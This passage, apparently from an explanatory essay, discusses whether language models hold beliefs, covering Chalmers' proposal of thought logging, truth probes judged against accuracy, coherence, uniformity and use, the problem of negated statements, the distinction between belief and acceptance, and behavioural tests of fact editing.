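For safety, Chalmers wants something closer to a list of beliefs and goals. He proposes "thought logging", in which a second system records the propositional attitudes of an AI system over time. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement that moving the queen to f8 has a 0.8 probability of winning, and then the goal of making that move.

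He finds that existing methods supply only parts of this. Sparse autoencoders can produce an open-ended list of active concepts, but they mostly don't show how the concepts combine into propositions. Probes can detect propositions, but usually only ones that researchers chose beforehand, such as "there is a black disc on e4" in the Othello work. A model's written reasoning comes in sentences, but it often misdescribes what led to the answer.

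In 2024, Feng and colleagues trained one probe to find names in a model's activations and another to find countries, and used a third to detect which name was bound to which country. Together, the probes could read out propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". With 100 names and 50 countries, this approach could cover 5,000 propositions using 150 concepts and a way to bind them. If a model works like this, searching for a separate direction for each proposition would be a mistake. The propositions could still be discrete in the sense that we could change where the model represents Greg as living without changing where it represents anyone else as living. But Feng and colleagues read out what a text had just stated, so we can't infer from this how the weights store facts from training.

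Chalmers observes that a complete log of lasting beliefs would be infinite, because someone who believes a proposition p arguably also believes "p or q" for every proposition q. A finite network therefore cannot store a separate record for each of these beliefs. At most, it could store discrete records for a core set and work out the rest when needed. Anyone who claims that a model's beliefs are discrete has to specify which beliefs they mean.

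Chalmers does not think propositional attitudes require an architecture built around them, and notes that Ramsey and colleagues disagree. He is also willing to use a broad notion on which even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal. A log of attitudes in this sense could help us predict a model's behaviour without showing that any entry corresponded to a separate part of the network. Ideally, he would add "reason logging", which links an attitude to the earlier ones that played a substantial role in producing it. But this would require answering the question about Clouseau, because the log would have to leave out beliefs the system had but did not use.

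### Reading truth from activations

Most attempts to find beliefs in language models look for an internal mark of truth. If a model marks "Paris is in France" as true and "Paris is in Japan" as false, and uses these marks when it writes, it has something like beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for such a mark:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about facts that the model should know.
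- Coherence: it is consistent across related sentences, including different wordings of the same claim.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it in deciding what to write.

Each condition is a matter of degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein argue that none is sufficient alone. In their own tests, truth probes had failed on negated statements. Azaria and Mitchell had trained these probes on statements such as "Penguins can fly" but not on negations such as "Penguins cannot fly". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negations, even if the probes had trained on some other negated sentences.

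Friedman and Duede describe later work by Bürger and colleagues that suggests a reason. Bürger's team found two relevant directions, a general one for truth and one whose relation to truth depends on whether the statement is negated. In an idealised version, the readings would be as follows.

| Statement | General direction | Direction that depends on negation |
|---|---|---|
| True, not negated | 1 | 1 |
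| False, not negated | −1 | −1 |
| True, negated | 1 | −1 |
| False, negated | −1 | 1 |

A probe trained only on statements without negation can classify them all correctly using either direction. If it uses the direction that depends on negation, it will misclassify every negated statement. If it adds the two readings, the sum will be 0 for every negated statement, whether true or false. Training on both kinds of statement solves the problem in this example but not in Herrmann and Levinstein's experiments, so the full explanation must be more complicated.

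Coherence also doesn't show that a probe tracks truth. If a probe gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, it should give "Paris is not in France" 0.1. We can run this check without knowing the answers, for example on the claim that the Milky Way has an even number of stars. But a probe that tracks what most Westerners believe would pass many of the same checks. It can also pass an accuracy test, since researchers have to use settled facts, which most people tend to believe.

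Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, discuss a general version of this problem. If a frog's brain responds to flies and sometimes to bees, we could say it represents "fly or bee" and is never wrong. A common solution is to say that a state represents what it has the function of detecting, where evolution or training supplies the function. This may not be enough for truth in language models, because training on text rewards predicting what people write, and later training rewards answers that people rate highly. Both could give a state the function of tracking what people accept instead of what is true.

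The evidence on the other conditions is mixed. Marks and Tegmark found that the truth direction differed between positively and negatively worded statements about cities, which counts against uniformity. Later work found a direction that carries over to new topics. Marks and Tegmark also found that changing the candidate truth representation could alter whether a model treated a statement as true, which is evidence of use. But Herrmann and Levinstein stress that a belief can guide behaviour in many ways. A model needs true beliefs to deceive someone as much as to inform them, so we can't say what a belief should make a model write unless we know its goals.

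None of the four conditions requires beliefs to be discrete. A model could use a single truth direction for every statement, with the rest of the activation determining which statement it is about. The direction would then mark the attitude of believing, and finding it would not show that the model stores each believed proposition separately. Flipping the mark on "Paris is in France" might change the model's answer during one run, but it would not change the stored fact.

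Coherence makes discreteness harder to test because changing one belief should also change the beliefs that depend on it, as in the example of the unplugged phone. A model whose beliefs were wholly independent would pass a naive test of isolation, even though its beliefs would not be coherent.

### Belief, acceptance and behaviour

Friedman and Duede doubt that probes can identify beliefs unless researchers also study behaviour in many settings. They distinguish believing a claim from accepting it, which means treating it as a good enough basis for action. While arguing a case, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent without believing it. Acceptance can be accurate, fairly coherent and useful across many subjects, so it may satisfy all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. But acceptance varies with what is at stake, whereas beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across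 contexts.

This is a serious problem for language models, which readily adopt roles. When Kozlowski and colleagues gave a model a political persona, their truth classifiers rated controversial statements differently. The model's beliefs might have changed, it might have accepted the persona's views for the conversation, or the classifiers might have been detecting something else. A probe tested in only one setting could not distinguish these possibilities.

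But the objection is strongest against that way of using probes, and researchers can use them differently. They could give a model new evidence about a claim in one set of prompts and change only the practical consequences in another. If the probe's truth reading changed with the evidence but not with the consequences, it would look more like belief. Friedman and Duede say that designing suitable data for this would be a research task in itself, which is more a practical obstacle than a reason to think it impossible.

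They propose to start with behaviour and systematically vary the model's training, its prompts, the tools it can use and how much of the conversation it can see. One of their examples, from a 2017 paper by Krakauer and colleagues, concerns fish that sense their surroundings with electric fields. Researchers had studied the fish's responses to electrical signals that covered the whole body. They didn't learn that prey produce signals covering a small area until they watched the fish hunt. They then tested signals of that kind and discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed.

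The example supports using behaviour to decide what to look for, but the researchers still had to find the mechanism. Millière and Buckner warn that behaviour can also mislead, because models sometimes succeed by exploiting superficial patterns. They recommend combining careful behavioural experiments with interventions. The question about Clouseau requires this combination, because he would behave the same whichever answer were true. Friedman and Duede do not reject such work, though they expect it to provide the smaller part of the explanation.

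Their approach would make tests of fact editing more demanding. Meng and colleagues already test behaviour by comparing a model's answers before and after an edit, but a stored fact should also affect the model's actions. If we edit a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome and give it a tool for booking flights, it should book a flight to Rome for someone who wants to see the tower. If it says "Rome" but books a flight to Paris, the edit has changed some of its answers but left another copy of the original fact in use.
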